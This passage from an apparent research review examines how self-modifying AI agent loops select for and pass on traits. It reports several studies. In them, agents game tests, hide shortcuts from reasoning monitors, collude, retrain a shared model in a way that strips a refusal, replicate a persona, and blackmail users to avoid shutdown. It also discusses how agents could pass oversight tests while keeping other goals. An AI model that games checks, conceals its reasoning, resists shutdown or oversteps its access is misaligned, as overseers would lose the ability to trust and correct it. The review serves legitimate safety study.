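| Memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow experiment is the closest to a self-modification loop, since it compared variants and kept the one with the best programming score. The winning workflow produced three answers and combined them. The seemingly harmless combining step tended to favor detailed answers, and for a harmful request the more detailed answer was often the more dangerous one. The programming score neither rewarded harm nor protected refusals.

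Safety also fell when models trained themselves on problems they invented, even when those problems contained nothing openly harmful. That decline was gradual, but a change in memory could have a sudden effect. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

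In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote histories in which a shortcut had usually succeeded, then gave the agents a new case where it was wrong. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the histories. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The test did not measure how often agents would accumulate such misleading histories on their own.

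The tool results are harder to interpret because there is no earlier version for comparison. Agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases, and even the best model refused only 7.3 percent of outside programs with hidden malicious code. This behavior is careless, but the results don't show that the agents became less safe.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments designed to reward agents for departing from their training. In one experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2 from their reward, or with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained some agents to use the tool, gave them up to five rounds of easy problems, and then tested them on hard ones. In one trained version, tool use on the hard problems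 fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent and accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The original model's accuracy fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent.

Using the tool less raised the trained agent's payoff by about 0.2 units per hard problem, but its lower accuracy reduced that payoff by 0.7. The change therefore does not seem to be the drift towards self-interest that Han and colleagues describe. The agent had carried a habit from easy problems over to hard ones, which left both it and the overseer worse off.

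Their second experiment did reward breaking the rule, but only if enough of the eight agents chose to collude. When four were needed, training against collusion cut the rate from 76.8 percent to 57.1 or 35.7 percent, depending on the method. When two or four were enough, early successes led more agents to collude over three rounds. When six or eight were needed, agents often all but stopped colluding after early failures. In a third experiment, on group bargaining, the effects of training lasted better, and trained agents kept to their assigned roles while untrained ones increasingly abandoned them.

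These agents learned from a shared history in their prompts, and none left copies of itself. The results show that experience can override training, which could introduce unsafe variants into a self-modification loop, but they don't show which of those variants would spread.

### A penalty that reached the evidence

Google has reported a case in which training removed signs of misbehaviour but left the misbehaviour in place. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model.

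During training, the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61 percent less often in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs reliably track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

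Training here adjusted a single network towards whatever earned more reward, and no variants competed to leave descendants. But selection among lineages, like training, can favour any behaviour that avoids a penalty. A loop that marked variants down for mentioning shortcuts in their logs might favour those that took shortcuts without mentioning them, but nobody ran that experiment here.

The result also complicates Boudry's argument that retraining makes deception a disadvantage. Retraining does that only if it penalises the deception itself. If the penalty depends on visible signs of deception, agents that hide those signs can gain an advantage.

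### Gaming, deception and opposed goals

An agent games a test if it raises its score without doing what the test is meant to measure. It deceives a person if it gives them a false belief in order to gain from it, or if selection favours its behaviour because that behaviour fools people. It has a goal opposed to the overseer's if, across different situations, it pursues an outcome that the overseer's success would prevent.

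Gaming is well documented. Ofria's programs, GenProg's empty list and variant 114 all did well on a measure while defeating its purpose. The first two cases involved no language model that could have planned this.

The evidence of deception is weaker. Anyone who trusted variant 114's score would have had a false belief about it, but a program awarded the score and no person's opinion affected it. The customer-service agent's rating depended on a customer's opinion, but the agent won a good rating by bribing the customer with the business's money rather than by lying. Google's run comes closest to deception, because the model could avoid a penalty by staying silent, which would have misled anyone who relied on its reasoning to find shortcuts. The run shows that training can reward concealment, but it doesn't show that the model understood it was misleading a reader. None of these experiments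 shows selection among self-modifying agents spreading a trait because it fooled people.

None of them shows an opposed goal either. Variant 114 broke an explicit instruction, as an agent that wanted to escape oversight might do. But a comment in its new code describes the change only as a switch to a structured format, and a careless agent might have made the same edit. Testing the variant and its descendants against other kinds of check could help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour, though coding tasks give an agent few chances to reveal a wider aim.

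### Whether objective scoring would help

Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria. No person's opinion would then affect which agents the program copies, so an agent couldn't gain descendants by winning people over. These experiments don't contradict that narrow claim.

But Ofria's programs, GenProg and variant 114 all defeated automatic tests. Objective scoring kept them from exploiting a person's judgement, though they could still exploit errors in the measurement. It also didn't protect qualities that the score left out. The workflow search scored programs by whether they worked, and the refusal rate for harmful requests still fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent.

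Removing human judgement also removes a useful check. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. Evolution produced layouts that scored very well by a standard measure, but an expert saw chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept. A person would likewise reject a sorting program that always returns an empty list. People are better at catching crude exploits like these than subtle deception, so an overseer might do best to have a program award the scores and allow people to veto the winners. The veto would bring back some reward for fooling people, but only for agents that had already passed the automatic tests.

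In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) explores how good a test needs to be. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate real value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, although nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone.

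When test scores and real value were unrelated, selection raised the expected share of deceptive beliefs from 25 percent to about 35 percent. When scores matched real value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the outcome, so the quality of the test mattered far more than the strength of selection. In later simulations with mutation, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the evaluator improved over time and the tests adapted to the population.

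An overseer can also leave some checks out of the score. In Google's comparison run, the penalty did not affect the reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful for detecting shortcuts. A self-modification loop could record each agent's tool use somewhere the agents can't edit, and use the record only for inspection. But if the overseer deleted every variant that looked bad in the record, selection could favour variants that evade it, as happened with Ofria's test. The overseer could instead repair the score and restart from an archive saved before the exploit appeared. The record would then seldom decide which individual variants reproduce, so selection would have fewer chances to favour those that evade it.

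## Whether goals are inherited when agents rewrite themselves

Restarting from an old archive removes a bad aim only if the aim lies in something the archive stores. Restoring archived code does not restore an earlier language model, so it can't remove an aim that the model supplies. Selection among agents, lineages or teams can likewise shape only goals that differ among them and that children tend to share with their parents.

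### How biased editing can outweigh selection

Suppose that half of the variants in a population report their failures honestly, and that these have 1.2 times as many children as the variants that hide failures, perhaps because the overseer catches some of the hiders. If every child copied its parent exactly, the honest share would rise from 50 to 54.5 percent in one generation. Now suppose that the editing step turns one in ten children of honest parents into hiders, for instance by "tidying" their logs, and never makes a hider's child honest. That removes 5.5 percentage points, so the honest share falls to 49.1 percent. In the Price equation, the selection term is +0.045 and the transmission term is −0.055.

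The honest share keeps falling until it reaches 40 percent, where the two terms balance. If editing corrupted one child in twenty, the share would settle at 70 percent. If it corrupted more than one in six, honest reporting would die out however long the overseer kept rewarding it.

If children's aims had nothing to do with their parents', the transmission term would cancel the whole effect of selection in every generation. Scoring lineages or teams does not avoid this problem, because splitting the Price equation by level divides only the selection term. Biased editing can also help the overseer, since an editor that tended to restore honest reporting could keep it common even where selection favored hiding failures.

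### What a variant passes on

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began to develop a theory of machines that reproduce. According to Ren and colleagues, he separated the mechanism that builds a new machine from the description it follows, which can be copied and varied. For an AI agent, that description has several parts, and each can change in its own way.

| What the child receives | How faithfully it passes on | How an aim could change |
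|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exactly, if the child uses the same file | Further training may weaken a refusal or add a preference |
| Code | Exactly, apart from the edit | An edit may remove a check or alter a report |
| Instructions | Exactly if a program copies the text, loosely if a model rewrites it | A rewrite may shift the emphasis, and another model may read the same words differently |
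| Memory | Exactly if the child gets the file, though notes record events selectively | A lesson from one bad run may become a standing rule |
| Training data | The child keeps only what training extracts from it | The data may carry traits that no reader can see |

In many current loops the weights never change, but lineages can still differ widely in the priorities written into their prompts. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only the system prompt passed from parent to child. In the market that fined wrong answers, prompts in the final rounds included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". In the market that charged for tokens, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". These differences were enough to produce the gap in accuracy between the two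 markets.

The model's own motives don't vary in such a loop, so agents can evolve quite different working priorities while sharing any deeper aims the model has. Comparing lineages would not reveal those aims.

### Separating selection from the rewriter's habits

When instructions are copied loosely, it is hard to tell which changes selection caused. In the market study, Claude received a parent's prompt and an instruction to rewrite it "with variation". The instruction allowed changes to the structure, constraints and framing, and did not mention accuracy or length. The model could still have a bias, such as toward longer and more careful prompts, that would push every lineage in the same direction even without selection.

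The neutral condition, in which the researchers removed and copied agents at random, shows roughly how far such habits and chance could move a population. Token use rose from 310 to 383 per problem, but neither this rise nor the change in accuracy was statistically significant over ten runs. Pilgrim and colleagues then compared the final round of each market with the final round of this control. They could attribute three of the four changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in the market that fined errors, and the falls in accuracy and token use in the other market. Token use in the market that fined errors also rose, from 312 to 443, but they could not attribute this to selection because the final figure did not differ significantly from the control's 383.

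The effect of selection in the market that charged for tokens also looks larger when measured against the control. That market replaced an average of 1.99 agents per round and the control replaced 2, so their prompts were rewritten about the same number of times. The market's accuracy ended 57 points below the control's, but only 27 points below its own starting value. The other market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so the model had far fewer rewrites in which to introduce its habits into the prompts. The control may therefore overstate how much those habits contributed to that market's gains.

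Selection also reduced the variation it depended on. By the last round, the largest founding lineage averaged 93 percent of agents in the market that charged for tokens, compared with 47 percent in the other market and 32 percent in the control. With few other founding lineages left in the market that charged for tokens, further change there had to come almost entirely from new rewrites within the largest one.

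### Traits that pass through training data

An agent that trains its successor may pass on more than it or its overseer can see in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when this happens. Their procedure had four steps:

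1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the prompt about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

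The researchers trained the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" sets how complex the addition can be. When a preference for an animal passed to the students, the effect was usually strongest at a middling rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

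The effect also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and in the test. The table shows how often students trained with rank-32 additions named the wolf after learning from a wolf-loving teacher. The Qwen model named it 8.9 percent of the time before training.

| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
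| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the repeated words themselves. Applying the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the preference, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Cloud and others had found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not publish how its training service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies.

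A self-modification loop could meet these conditions without anyone intending it. If an agent trained its successor with LoRA on its own output, and the successor kept the same system prompt, training and use would match by default. Reading the data would not reveal the problem, because the numbers had already passed a filter. Training all the weights, or changing the prompt afterwards, might prevent the transfer. But a preference for wolves is much simpler than a plan, and these experiments don't show that a complex goal can pass through numbers. Loops that edit only the scaffold don't train the model, so they can't pass on preferences this way.

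### When the editing procedure is inherited too

The transmission term can itself evolve if agents inherit the procedure that edits them. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recall that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a procedure written by people, which agents could not change, to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* extends that system by removing this procedure. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and an editor, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The underlying model stays frozen, and in the main experiments agents can't change how they are scored or how parents are chosen.

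The researchers tested whether editing skill carries over to an unfamiliar task. They took hyperagents that had evolved while judging research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and had them produce agents that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the editor fixed for 50 iterations.

| What the new run inherited | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 |
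| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Editor only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the editor. The original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain may have been easy to achieve. The result for the task agent alone was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval that reached 0.560. Even so, the experiment shows that inheriting a way of editing can matter more than inheriting a way of doing tasks.

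An aim in the editor may not affect the score of the agent that carries it. Its effects appear in that agent's children, so scoring agents individually detects it late, if at all. The researchers had to consider descendants when they picked hyperagents to transfer. They chose those whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit to improvements that came many generations later.

In the earlier example, suppose one editor corrupts 10 percent of honest children and another corrupts 2 percent. The honest descendants of the more careful editor would multiply about 9 percent faster per generation. Selection among lineages could therefore favour faithful editors when honesty helps a lineage spread, but when hiding failures helps it spread, selection would favour editors that introduce the trick.

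Some hyperagents also developed a persistent memory, where an agent can record an aim for later editing steps. In one set of notes, an agent recorded that one version of the paper reviewer was too harsh and that a later one was better balanced. After another edit, the reviewer accepted 94 percent of papers and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. In its next note, the agent set a target of rejecting 55 to 65 percent and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers. The overseer had asked for agreement with real decisions, and the agent added the rejection target itself. The target was a sensible correction here, but if it stayed in memory after conditions changed, later versions could keep pursuing it for no good reason.

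### Borrowing between lineages

Inheritance is harder to trace when an agent learns from another lineage. In Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine, the program compares two agents' attempts at the same task. If one succeeded and the other failed, the failing agent studies both records and edits its own code to adopt whatever made the difference, but the program does not splice in the other agent's code. When testing agents, the program gives priority to tasks that others have failed, partly so that different lineages will have attempted the same tasks.

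A failed attempt alone shows only that something in the agent went wrong, but another agent's success at the same task helps narrow down the cause. Without this method, the loop's score on Polyglot fell from 93.2 to 74.6 percent. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the simpler Huxley-Gödel Machine scored higher than 74.6 percent without any borrowing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

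Borrowing changes which lineage benefits from selection. The program may pick a successful agent as a parent, find that a partner from another lineage failed a task the first agent solved, and edit the partner instead, so the child belongs to the partner's lineage. A record of parents and children would show the source of the child's code but not of the new idea.

Borrowing also reduces the differences between lineages. Suppose every variant in one lineage has some habit and no variant in another does. Suppose also that one edit in ten, in either lineage, replaces a variant's version of this trait with the other lineage's. The gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to 80 after one generation and 33 after five. If the habit affects how many children a variant has, the lineages' difference in fitness shrinks too, and selection between two lineages of equal size would have 11 percent of its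 original strength after five generations.

Some traits, however, are easier to borrow from another lineage than others. An editor can borrow a way of testing code because it appears in the record of an attempt, but an aim that never affected the attempt would not appear there. Without borrowing, an aim that happened to arise in the most skilled lineage would spread along with the skill, which biologists call hitchhiking. Borrowing lets other lineages copy the skill without the aim, so it can weaken selection for aims that don't affect performance.

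### Replacing the model beneath every agent

All of these loops keep the old variants alongside the new ones, but an agent can also change what every later agent runs on. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment on a model with downloadable weights. The same model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp. The application initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect output and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training.

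The agent traced the fault to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and all future instances of the coding agent. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

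Irregular also showed that this kind of update could have lasting side effects. An updated model could retain sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had learned, and every service and coding agent that used the shared model inherited the change.

Replacing the model that agents run on could change an agent's behaviour even if its own code stayed the same, and a record of code edits would not include the change. The new model would replace the old one without having competed against it. If all the agents stop refusing a request at once, selection among them can't restore the refusal, because they no longer differ in it. Selection could restore it only if they were compared with systems that kept the old model. To reverse the change, an overseer would need a saved copy of the old weights, because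 the old code alone would run on the new model.

Improvements to an agent's code can survive a change of model. Liu and colleagues evolved a scaffold with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested it with two other models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 50.0 percent of the tasks with the original scaffold and 66.7 percent with the evolved one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 45.0 to 75.0 percent. A lineage could therefore keep its working methods when its model changes, while losing any aims that came from the old weights.

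### Successors chosen on purpose

The coding agent in Irregular's experiment was trying to repair an application. An agent with more foresight might consider what goals its successor would have. Schmidhuber's ideal Gödel Machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is better by its present goals, so it would normally reject a successor that pursued something else. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm undid self-modifications that had not led to faster reward over the long run, which protects performance but gives no special protection to a goal.

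A practical agent would have to check, without proof, that its successors keep its goal. Suppose that 90 percent of the successors it drafts do so and that a lost goal never returns. Without checking, a lineage has a 35 percent chance of still having the goal after ten generations. If each agent discards nine in ten of the drafts whose goal has changed, and none of the others, the chance rises to 90 percent. But an agent may be no better than its overseer at recognising a goal from behaviour, and each rewrite would also have to preserve the check.

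Some evidence suggests that a model can help copy a character into another model. In *persona self replication experiment*, researchers took an "awakened" persona from online communities and trained GPT-4o to support it. They gave the persona training tools and access to Claude as a helper, then had it direct its own replication into an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and into Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The persona persisted in the copies without its original system prompt, and the original had difficulty telling the copies from itself. This shows that the persona could direct its own replication, but because the researchers set that task, the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would choose to replicate. A recognisable character may also survive copying more easily than a goal that rarely shows in behaviour.

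Resisting shutdown is related to protecting a goal but different from it, because an agent that cared only about its goal might accept its own deletion if a successor would faithfully pursue that goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios from the previous year in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. None of these experiments shows an agent in a self-modification loop choosing successors to protect a goal.

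Whether such a choice would count as selection depends on how the agent makes it. If the agent drafts ten successors and keeps one that shares its goal, it is selecting as a breeder does, because the drafts vary, some resemble the parent more than others, and only one goes on to reproduce. In a Price equation for the whole population, this choice belongs to the transmission term, unless the drafts are counted as members of the population, which moves it into the selection term. If the agent instead designs a single successor to its own specification, it has nothing to select among at that step, although the program can still select among the finished successors of different agents.

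The program's selection would still matter if agents chose their successors carefully. Careful choice would make goals more heritable, preserving differences between lineages that careless editing would have blurred. If those goals affected test results, the program would have more variation to select from. An agent that rejected better-scoring drafts to protect its goal would also tend to be outcompeted by rivals that accepted such drafts. It could avoid this by choosing successors that kept the goal but behaved in tests exactly as the overseer wanted. Test results would then not distinguish between the goals, so only chance or the agents' own choices would determine which ones became common.
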